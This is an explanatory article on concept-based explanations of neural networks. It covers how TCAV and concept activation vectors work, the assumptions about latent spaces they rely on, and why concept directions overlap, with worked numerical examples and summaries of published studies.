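# Concept entanglement in latent spaces and the assumptions behind concept-based explanations of neural networks

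## How does a concept-based explanation work?

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms of properties that people can name and recognise in examples, such as stripes, the colour red, a bone spur on an X-ray or a positive tone in a film review. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. The details of that arithmetic are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. To identify a zebra in a photograph, a network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. These come without labels, and concept-based methods try to label them afterwards.

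Most concept-based explanations tie each concept to a direction in the network's activation space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known procedure, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), for image classifiers. Much of the later work builds on TCAV or tries to fix it.

### Cutting the network in two

We can split a network f at a chosen layer into two functions, g and h, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). The function g covers everything up to and including that layer, and h covers everything after it. For an input x, g(x) is a list of m activations, or equivalently a point in an m-dimensional space called the layer's latent space. The function h turns this point into a raw score for each class, and the score for class k, before conversion into a probability, is the logit hₖ.

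These spaces have many dimensions. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, count 100,352 after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and up to 1,049,600 in a more recent model. People can't visualize such a space, and its individual coordinates often have no clear meaning to them.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1 indicating how strongly the concept is present. An explanation needs a substitute for this function that uses only the network's activations. TCAV uses one of the simplest substitutes, a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

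### From example pictures to a vector

The user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects pictures that show it. The user also collects a second set of pictures for comparison, usually at random. The two sets make up the probe dataset. The pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's classes.

A small set of pictures is often enough. Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine for one of their tests. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up, with 50 pictures per concept from Broden, a collection of images with labels for textures and objects. It also uses ten random sets of 50 pictures each from ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which the networks were trained.

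Running both sets through g gives two clouds of points in latent space. A linear classifier then looks for a vector v and a number b such that, for an activation a,

v · a + b > 0 if the picture shows the concept, and v · a + b ≤ 0 if it does not.

The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The vector v is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the concept's side. Scaled to length one, v is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The split is rarely perfect. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual accuracy of these classifiers as 80 to 95 per cent.

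If the classifier does no better than guessing on pictures it did not train on, there is no direction worth using at this layer, and the analysis should stop. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer of the networks they examined, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects, was higher in layers closer to the output. Partly for this reason, Nicolson and colleagues work with later layers, and they keep only CAVs whose classifier reaches at least 90 per cent accuracy.

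### From the vector to a score

An accurate classifier shows that the activations carry information about stripes. It does not show that stripes have anything to do with the answer "zebra". To get at this, TCAV takes a photograph of a zebra, moves its activation a tiny step along the CAV and checks whether the zebra logit goes up or down. The rate of change is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

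S(x) = ∇hₖ(g(x)) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ is a list of m numbers, one for each activation. Each number is the rate at which the logit rises as that activation grows. The dot product multiplies the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adds the results.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and the CAV for stripes was (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the gradient is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of length 0.1 along the CAV raises the zebra logit by about 0.04. For a second photograph, the gradient is (−1, 0.5), so the sensitivity is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 and the same step lowers the logit by about 0.02. The sensitivities can differ in sign because h is not linear, so its gradient depends on the point in latent space.

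If we repeat this for 100 zebra photographs and 70 of them give a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.7. The score is the share of a class's examples whose sensitivity to the concept is positive. A score near 1 means that a nudge towards stripes raises the network's "zebra" output for almost all the photographs, a score near 0 usually means that it lowers the output for almost all of them, and a score around 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

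A score of 0.7 means that the sensitivity is positive for 70 per cent of the photographs, not that stripes account for 70 per cent of the decision. The score does not depend on the size of each sensitivity, so 70 photographs at +0.001 and 30 at −5 would also give 0.7, although the nudge would then greatly lower the output for "zebra" on average. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes the sizes into account, but they chose the count because it is simple to interpret.

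### Could random pictures have given the same score?

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, will yield a CAV, and a meaningless vector can get an impressive score. The extreme case is a layer followed only by linear operations. The gradient there is the same for every picture, so every vote is the same and a single CAV scores exactly 0 or exactly 1, whatever it represents. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their tests.

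For the other layers, Kim and colleagues use a significance test. They train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random pictures each time. A two-sided t-test, corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, then checks whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with chance more directly. They also train CAVs to separate one random set from another, and use the mean score of these random CAVs as the baseline, which is often very close to 0.5. The concept passes if the mean of its own scores, usually over 30 CAVs, differs from that baseline at p < 0.01 in Welch's t-test, which does not require the two groups to have equal variance.

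The test does catch errors. Kim and colleagues found that in one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras. The test rejected those CAVs, and among the ones that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept. But the test redraws only the random pictures and uses the same concept pictures in every run. If all the striped examples were also black and white, a vector for "black and white" could pass.

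Even with a sensible concept, the same network may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They proved, under fairly mild conditions, that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random pictures grows. The variance of the score may not shrink at the same rate, because some photographs have a sensitivity close to zero, and its sign keeps changing between runs however precise the CAV becomes. For a stable score, they therefore advise spreading the random pictures over several runs and averaging the results, as Kim and colleagues had already suggested.

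*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) argues for training one CAV on all the pictures instead of spreading them across several. It also replaces the yes-or-no vote with a graded one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as roughly a half. Under a Gaussian model of the noise, the resulting score can match the expected result of the averaging method with no more variance. This seems the better fix, since the hard cut at zero causes the problem rather than a shortage of pictures.

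Other recent versions change the vector itself. Schmalwasser and colleagues replace the trained classifier with a difference of averages, which is 46 times faster on average. He and colleagues fuse the CAVs of several layers because scores can vary a lot from layer to layer. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compute the vector so that signals unrelated to the concept distort it less.

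### What a heat map leaves out

Before TCAV, the usual way to explain an image classifier was a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it matters to the output. If the map highlights a zebra's flank, it does not show whether the output depends on the stripes, the fur, the black-and-white colouring or the part of a horse-like outline. Each map also covers only one photograph, so anyone who wants to know how the classifier recognises zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression.

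A TCAV score is a single number relating a concept the user chooses to a whole class, so users can test their suspicions about a model. In two widely used classifiers, Kim and colleagues confirmed some unsurprising links, such as between red and fire engines, and some less comfortable ones, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron". The concept "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tested, which fits earlier work in which an image generated to activate the dumbbell neuron contained an arm.

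They also tried the method on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. At the mildest grade, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at the mild grade. A heat map could have marked the spot on the retina, but she would have had to work out for herself what about it mattered to the model.

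Kim and colleagues compared concept-based explanations with heat maps in an experiment where the right answer was roughly known. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different proportions of wrong captions. A network might then rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured how far each network's accuracy fell on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched the results of this test. They then showed 50 people heat maps from two of the networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. The participants picked the more important one 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

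This is decent evidence against relying on heat maps alone. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the 50 people judged only heat maps and were not asked to interpret TCAV scores. The picture and the caption, which is a strip of text in the image, are also about as distinct as two concepts can be, so they are easier to separate than stripes and zebras.

### Explaining a finished model or building one around concepts

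TCAV is a post-hoc method. It analyses a trained network without changing it, and the user can test any concept at any time. The alternative is to build the concepts into the network from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) trains a network to predict a fixed list of labelled concepts first and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the list has ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For distinguishing 200 bird species, it has 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

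The advantage of a bottleneck model is that a user can edit its concepts. If the model predicts a bone spur and the radiologist sees that it is an artefact of the image, she can correct that entry and the model recomputes the grade. A CAV does not allow such corrections. Any loss of accuracy was small in these two tasks. The bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network on the knees, and the best of them misclassified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network.

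The drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts before training and label them in the training data. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) object in *Concept Activation Regions* that this assumes people already know which concepts matter for the task, which they don't when the task is poorly understood. Newer variants avoid some of the labelling. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and a concept layer is then fitted on top of an already trained network, using a second model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Other methods start without a list of concepts and search the latent space for recurring patterns, which people name afterwards. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known current example.

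Koh and colleagues also tested how well a linear classifier could recover their concepts from an ordinary network that had never trained on them. It got 9.3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the bottleneck models. The ordinary network also did worse on the knee X-rays. Ordinary training does not push a network to arrange its activations to match human concepts, but TCAV depends on that arrangement. A flat boundary must separate each concept from everything else, one vector must fit all the concept's examples, and no other concept can be mixed into that vector.

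## What do these methods assume about a model's latent space?

The finding that stripes raise a network's "zebra" output depends on six assumptions. Five concern how the network arranges and uses its activations, and the sixth concerns the example pictures. Each applies at a particular step of the method and leads to a particular mistake if it is false.

| Assumption | Step where it enters | Mistaken conclusion if it fails |
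|---|---|---|
| **Separability:** a flat boundary divides examples with the concept from examples without it | Training the linear classifier | "The network has not learned stripes", when it encodes them in a way that no flat boundary can capture |
| **Single vector:** one vector describes all the concept's examples | Replacing the examples with one CAV | "Stripes raise the output", when only broad stripes do |
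| **No overlap:** different concepts occupy different parts of latent space | Comparing the scores of several concepts | "Stripes and spots both matter", when the same activations produce both scores |
| **Exclusive meaning:** the label says everything the vector encodes | Naming the vector | "Stripes raise the output", when the vector also encodes grassland |
| **Use:** the model relies on any concept that a classifier can read from the activations, or that moves the output | Interpreting the accuracy or the score | "The network recognises zebras by their stripes", when it ignores that information |
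| **Representative examples:** the probe dataset shows the concept as the model met it | Collecting the pictures | "Stripes do not matter for zebras", when the examples were all striped fabrics |

The six assumptions are logically distinct, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Classifier accuracy, which users check most often, is mainly evidence about separability.

### Where do a concept's examples lie?

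When separability fails, accuracy on new pictures is low, so the failure is easy to notice but harder to interpret. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) points out that accuracy is low both when the network has not learned the concept and when it encodes the concept non-linearly.

High accuracy on the training pictures is weak evidence that a flat boundary separates a concept in general. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested 148 object concepts, such as buildings, dogs and cars, in a late layer of ResNet-50. For each concept, they used 50 training pictures that contained it and 50 that didn't, and a flat boundary divided them perfectly every time. The layer has far more dimensions than there were pictures, so a flat boundary could divide almost any two sets of them. On new pictures, the average accuracy was 81 per cent.

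A flat boundary can exist even when one vector describes the examples badly. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, therefore lists a second condition, which he notes is examined less often than separability. The activations must be homogeneous enough for a single vector to capture most of the concept's meaning. They may not be for cars, since Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, suggest that a network may treat near and distant cars as two different things. Both groups could lie on the same side of a flat boundary, and the CAV would then be a compromise between them. A small group would hardly affect the CAV, since training sets of only 50 to 100 samples already average out smaller groups.

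Assumptions about where a concept's examples lie in latent space vary in strength. The strongest is that a flat boundary separates them from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar make a weaker assumption, which they call concept smoothness. It requires only that the space divides into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, with neighbouring points in dense areas falling in the same region. Every concept with a flat boundary meets this condition, but so can concepts whose regions are curved or split into several pieces. Mikriukov and colleagues assume the least, treating a concept as a distribution of vectors that may have several peaks and may overlap with those of other concepts, as the distributions for cars, buses and trucks do in one layer of the object detector DETR.

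A weaker assumption about how the latent space separates concepts is more likely to be true, but it supports less of an explanation. TCAV can use one vector for every photograph because a flat boundary has the same perpendicular everywhere. If the boundary is curved, the perpendicular changes from point to point. If the distributions overlap, there may be no boundary between them, and we can only estimate the probability that a given activation comes from a truck rather than a bus.

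### Does the vector mean what its label says?

The no-overlap assumption concerns concepts that the user has named and wants to compare. Kim and colleagues expected it to fail for related concepts, noting that the CAVs for brown hair and black hair, for example, are often far from perpendicular. To address this, they train the classifier on one concept against the others, such as stripes against dots and mesh, which produces a relative CAV. This helps with the concepts the user has named, but the exclusive-meaning assumption also covers all the concepts the user hasn't named.

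Perfect separability guarantees neither of these. Suppose a layer has two activations and the network sees equal numbers of four kinds of picture:

- stripes on grassland, at (5, 0)
- neither stripes nor grassland, at (−5, 0)
- stripes alone, at (0, 0.5)
- grassland alone, at (0, −0.5)

If we compute each CAV as a difference of averages, stripes get the vector (5, 0.5) and grassland gets (5, −0.5). With a threshold of zero, each vector sorts all the pictures correctly. But the cosine of the angle between them is 0.98, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The sensitivities for the two concepts will have the same sign unless the output depends more than ten times as strongly on the second activation as on the first. A user would conclude that the network responds to both stripes and grassland, even though the method barely distinguishes them.

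A support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side, would produce different vectors for the same pictures: (0.1, 1) for stripes and (0.1, −1) for grassland. These vectors point in almost opposite directions. They also sort every picture correctly, so perfect accuracy isn't enough to identify the right vector.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a classifier trained without any examples of a concept can still detect it better than chance. For "horse", they trained an ordinary classifier, collected 50 pictures without horses that it had labelled as horses, and trained a second classifier to tell these from other pictures without horses. Across the 148 concepts, the second classifiers detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, against 81 per cent for the ordinary ones and 50 per cent for guessing. The average cosine between the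 two classifiers' vectors for the same concept was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

The cosine of 0.62 is partly due to the design, because the first classifier selected the pictures used to train the second. The accuracy is more worrying because it means that properties which merely accompany a concept can account for most of a probe's success. A stricter threshold, such as the 90 per cent that Nicolson and colleagues require, would exclude the average probe of either kind, but not one that relies on a property that almost always accompanies the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues more generally that it is difficult for any classifier to avoid using features that correlate with the label.

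### Does the model use the concept?

Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model's later layers ignore. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

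TCAV goes further than this kind of probing by measuring whether the output changes. Suppose the "zebra" logit is three times the first activation, and the second activation only records whether the photograph has a watermark. A classifier can detect watermarks perfectly, with the CAV (0, 1). The gradient of the logit is (3, 0), so the sensitivity is correctly 0 for every photograph, since the logit doesn't depend on the second activation.

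The TCAV score counts only positive sensitivities, so sensitivities of 0 give a score of 0, which a user would normally take to mean that watermarks lower the output. If the CAV tilts slightly, to (0.01, 1), every sensitivity becomes 0.03 and the score jumps to 1. The significance test can catch a tilt that comes from the random pictures, because its direction will change between runs. It can't catch one that comes from the concept pictures, which might happen if the watermarked pictures are a little more zebra-like.

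Even a large, repeatable effect on the output may not reflect how the model normally works. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines related methods that look for the part of a network's activations that plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. It shows that some linear methods can find "parasite" features, which imitate the variable by linking features that have no causal connection to it. In one task, the output changed as the proposed algorithm predicted, but for the wrong reason: the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

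### Do the examples show the concept as the model met it?

People usually choose a probe dataset because it has the labels they need. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formal version of what they then assume. The probe data and the task data may contain different inputs, but the probability that a given input shows the concept must be the same in both:

P_probe(concept | x) = P_task(concept | x).

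This condition is mild for labels such as "dog" or "chair", which mean the same thing in any collection of photographs. But a consistent label doesn't ensure that a classifier trained on one collection finds a vector that works for another. If all the dogs in the first collection are on sofas, for instance, the vector may partly represent sofas.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice matters. They took one network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, and explained it twice, using two collections with labelled objects. One was ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and the other was Pascal, with 10,103. They tried three methods:

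- **Predicting the network's output from the concept labels.** The main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal.
- **Labelling individual neurons.** Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels. One was a "pool table" neuron according to ADE20k and a "horse" neuron according to Pascal.
- **Computing CAVs.** For 32 fairly common concepts, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine below 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular.

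The classifiers behind the CAVs performed fairly well. Given one image with a concept and one without it, they scored the first higher 92 per cent of the time on ADE20k and 88 per cent on Pascal, averaged over the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the contents of the datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images.

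A low cosine can have other causes, though. As the stripes and grassland example shows, very different vectors can sort the same pictures equally well, and noise in the training adds to the difference. A useful baseline is the similarity between vectors for the same concept when only the random pictures change, which Nicolson and colleagues compute by averaging the cosine over all pairs of CAVs with different random sets. The hockey arena example avoids this problem because its method uses no vectors in latent space, and the explanation still changed completely. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but they acknowledge that few labelled collections are available. They also tested each method on only one model.

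The probe dataset also limits which concepts an explanation can mention. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that these concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are used to explain, although one would expect "bed" to be at least as easy to learn as "bedroom" if it explains "bedroom". They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the features of a ResNet-18 and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. Average precision is high when the classifier ranks the true examples first. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3 per cent for attributes and 65.9 per cent for species. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3 per cent, by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which scored lower.

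The comparison favours the classes, because the full network was trained on the scenes, while only a linear classifier on fixed features was trained on the concepts. So it doesn't prove that beds are harder to learn in general. But TCAV also depends on a linear classifier on fixed features, so the low figures are a reason for caution when using it.

### Does it matter which random pictures you use?

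The comparison examples shape a CAV as much as the concept examples do. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed that adding random examples makes a CAV more stable, for tables and text as well as images. But their analysis keeps the concept examples fixed and draws the random ones from a single source, so a very stable CAV can still depend on which concept examples were chosen and where the random ones came from.

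Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived formulas that make the dependence explicit. For a CAV computed as a difference of averages, the expected vector and its covariance, which describes its random variation, are

E[v] = μ_c − μ_r and Cov(v) = Σ_c/n_c + Σ_r/n_r.

Here μ_c and μ_r are the mean activations of the concept examples and the random comparison examples, Σ_c and Σ_r are their covariances, and n_c and n_r are the numbers of examples. Adding more random examples shrinks the last term but changes neither the term for the concept examples nor μ_r.

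Suppose the mean activation for striped pictures is (4, 1). If the comparison pictures have a mean of (1, 1), the CAV is (3, 0). If they come from another collection with a mean of (3, −2), the CAV is (1, 3). For a photograph with the gradient (1, −1), the sensitivity is 3 with the first vector and −2 with the second, so stripes appear to raise the output with the first and lower it with the second. Adding more pictures from either collection would not resolve the disagreement. TCAV's significance test would not reveal it either, because every run draws from the same collection. Schnoor and colleagues also show that someone could deliberately manipulate a CAV to change the scores.

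### The same problem in language models

In language models, researchers can vary the context of a concept more precisely. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested whether a vector for singular and plural subjects works on other types of sentence. In 95 per cent of the training examples, singular subjects came in simple phrases ("the grandfather") and plural ones in phrases with a relative clause. A difference-of-averages vector from GPT-2, an early language model, was 93 per cent accurate on new examples with the same pattern. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when number and phrase type were unrelated, and to 6 per cent when the pattern was reversed. The vector was almost certainly detecting relative clauses, since a detector of relative clauses would have scored about 95, 50 and 5 per cent.

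The number of the subject was still linearly separable, but nothing in the original examples led the simpler method to a direction that separated it. When Karlekar and colleagues fitted a direction shared by both sentence types, together with a correction for each type, the shared direction alone was 84.5 per cent accurate on the reversed examples. A correlation this strong is artificial. Karlekar and colleagues note that a vector may also fail in a new context because the model encodes the concept differently there. In that case, better-balanced examples would not produce one vector that works everywhere.

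Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) may have found such a case in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma 3, a language model from Google, yes-or-no questions with no earlier conversation, and fitted a vector that separated factual answers from false ones. When they then told the model it was "opposite day", false answers lay further in the vector's "factual" direction than true ones after a few exchanges. The vector might have captured only which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the training set and refitted it.

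The new vector also reversed, but more narrowly. After a replayed conversation about whether an AI is conscious, it still worked for basic science questions but reversed for questions about subjective experience, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. It is hard to say whether the model's encoding of factuality changed or the vector never represented factuality. Either way, examples from an empty conversation were a poor guide to what the vector would represent later.

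### Why use a flat boundary at all?

The main argument against using a more flexible classifier to address these problems is that it can learn the concept by itself. The activations usually contain enough information to reconstruct much of the input, so with enough examples a flexible classifier could learn to detect almost any concept, whether or not the network had learned it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probes to predict that instead. Since the labels meant nothing, a probe could only succeed by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

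| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was only 0.1 points better at the real task but far better at memorising nonsense, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this comparison as a way to check a probe.

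*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that a perfect match between a network and a proposed algorithm gives no information about the network unless the map between them is limited. The paper proves that, under fairly weak conditions, some non-linear map will match any network to any algorithm. In experiments, untrained language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to ...".

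Another reason to prefer linear probes is that most layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive, so the next layer could easily extract whatever a linear probe can. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts this as a decent heuristic but notes that small recurrent networks can learn clearly non-linear codes. Belinkov describes the opposing view that one should use the most powerful probe available to estimate how much information the activations contain. That is reasonable for testing whether the information is present at all, but explaining the model's behaviour requires information the model can readily use.

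The argument supports limited classifiers, and linear ones are not always very limited. Even Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2 per cent of the random labels right. When they cut their neural-network probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. In an image layer with 100,000 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labels for a hundred pictures. A linear boundary makes it harder for the probe to build a concept that the network lacks, but it doesn't stop the probe from using another concept that the network already has.

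## Why do the directions of different concepts overlap?

A CAV labelled "red" may also respond to triangles. Nicolson and colleagues give this problem, concept entanglement, a formal definition. The CAV for concept 1, v₁, is entangled with concept 2 if

a⁺ · v₁ > a⁻ · v₁

for every activation a⁺ of a probe picture with concept 2 and every activation a⁻ of a probe picture without it. If we sorted the probe pictures for "triangle" by their score on the red vector, every picture with a triangle would come before every picture without one.

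The directions of two concepts may overlap because the concepts occur together in the data, because one excludes or contains the other, or because the network has more features to store than dimensions. The procedure that computes the vectors may also mix two concepts that the network represents separately. Several of these causes usually act at once, and we can't tell which ones from a high similarity between two CAVs.

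### A strict definition and a looser measure

The definition is not symmetric. Suppose the probe pictures for "red" lie at (2, 3) and (2, −3) with the colour and at (0, 3) and (0, −3) without it. The probe pictures for "triangle" lie at (1, 1) with a triangle and at (0, 0) without one. If we compute each CAV by subtracting the average without the concept from the average with it, we get (2, 0) for red and (1, 1) for triangle.

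The triangle picture scores 2 on the red vector and the other picture scores 0, so the red vector is entangled with "triangle". On the triangle vector, the two red pictures score 5 and −1, and the two that aren't red score 3 and −3. The triangle vector is not entangled with "red", because the red picture that scores −1 is below the picture that scores 3, which isn't red.

The definition is also very strict, because a single exception violates it. The classifiers behind CAVs are rarely perfect, so most CAVs would fail the same test for their own concept on new pictures. In practice, researchers therefore use the cosine between two CAVs. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, treat a cosine near 1 as entanglement itself.

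The cosine is easier to work with, but it measures something slightly different. It is 0.71 for the red and triangle vectors in either order, so it does not capture the asymmetry. It also depends only on the two vectors, while the definition depends on where the pictures lie.

### Concepts that occur together

Erogullari and colleagues computed CAVs for attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labels such as "beard" and "smiling". Their networks had learned only to recognise blond hair. "High cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" often appear in the same photograph, and their CAVs were very similar. The CAVs for "mustache" and "makeup", which rarely appear together, pointed in roughly opposite directions.

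The training data and the probe data here came from the same collection, so the overlap could have arisen at either stage. The network may have learned to encode smiles and high cheekbones together, or it may encode them separately and the vectors may mix them because they often appear together in the probe pictures. Some of the overlap may also be correct, since smiling raises the cheeks. With synthetic pictures, researchers can control how often two concepts appear together. Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" grew more similar as they made the two coincide more often.

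Their work on skin cancer shows that the probe data can create overlap without any change to the network. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and computed CAVs for the signs that doctors look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random comparison pictures, the classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. They therefore switched to pictures in which doctors had marked the sign as absent, and accuracy rose to 60 to 75 per cent.

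But when Nicolson and colleagues used comparison pictures that weren't random, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. For example, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with the vector for "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept's vector. The pattern disappeared when they went back to random pictures. They suspect that the two vectors were similar because the concepts shared a comparison set.

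Each vector is a difference of averages, running from the mean of the "absent" pictures to the mean of its own pictures. If the three means are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors start at the same corner, 60 degrees apart. Their cosine is then 0.5, however much the network's representations of regular and irregular structures differ. The two vectors share "some vascular structure is visible", which is a sensible concept, but neither label describes it.

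### When the method creates the overlap

How much overlap can the method add by itself? To find out, we need a case where the right answer is known. Take a layer with two activations that stores two concepts in perfectly separate directions:

a = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + noise

Here c₁ is 1 if the picture shows the first concept and 0 if it doesn't, and c₂ is defined the same way for the second. The vector e₁ is (1, 0) and e₂ is (0, 1), so the true cosine is 0. Each concept appears in half the pictures, and 90 per cent of the pictures show both concepts or neither.

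Pictures with concept 1 have an average activation of (1, 0.9), because 90 per cent of them also show concept 2. Pictures without concept 1 average (0, 0.1). The difference is (1, 0.8), and the same calculation for concept 2 gives (0.8, 1). The cosine between the two vectors is 1.6/1.64, or about 0.98. The network stores the concepts at right angles, but a user would conclude that it hardly distinguishes them.

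A linear discriminant, a classical type of linear classifier, corrects for some of this. It divides the difference of averages by the variation that remains within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Among pictures with concept 1, the first activation varies only because of noise. The second also varies because concept 2 is missing from a tenth of these pictures, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the variance of the noise.

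With a noise variance of 0.01, the weights for concept 1 are 1/0.01 = 100 and 0.8/0.10 = 8. These weights give almost the true direction. With a noise variance of 1, they are 1 and 0.8/1.09 = 0.73, which is nearly as mixed as the difference of averages.

| Noise variance | True cosine | Difference of averages | Linear discriminant |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

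When there is little noise, the first activation reveals concept 1 almost perfectly, and the second adds almost nothing. When there is a lot of noise, concept 2 becomes useful evidence about concept 1 because the two often agree, and a classifier that ignored this evidence would make more mistakes. So the overlap between two classifier-based CAVs depends partly on how much noise the layer has, which is unrelated to how the network arranges the concepts.

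The example also shows a limit of the formal definition. Even with the true vector for concept 1, (1, 0), pictures with concept 2 score 0.8 higher on average than pictures without it, because most pictures with concept 2 also show concept 1. If the two concepts always coincided and there was no noise, the true vector would fully meet the definition of entanglement. To tell whether a vector encodes two concepts or the pictures merely contain both, we need probe pictures in which the concepts vary independently.

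### Detecting a concept and describing it

A classifier can also do worse than a difference of averages, as a second example shows. The concept again moves the activation by (1, 0), but there is no second concept. Instead, there are two sources of noise, both independent of the concept: one with a variance of 1 along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and one with a variance of 0.01 in every direction.

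With enough pictures, the noise averages out and the difference of averages gives the correct direction, (1, 0). The discriminant's weights are proportional to (1, −0.98), about 44 degrees away. The second activation contains no information about the concept, but the diagonal noise pushes both activations up or down together, so subtracting the second from the first cancels most of the noise and leaves the concept visible.

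This makes the discriminant a far better detector. With a threshold halfway between the two groups, it classifies more than 99.9 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 76 per cent for the difference of averages. But its weights don't show how the activations change when the concept appears, since the second activation doesn't change.

A vector that detects a concept is used to measure whether the concept is present, while a vector that describes it shows how the activations change when the concept is added. TCAV requires a vector that describes the concept, because it takes a step along the vector and treats the result as the effect of adding more of the concept. If the network's output depended only on the second activation, adding the concept would not change the output, but a step along the discriminant's vector would lower it.

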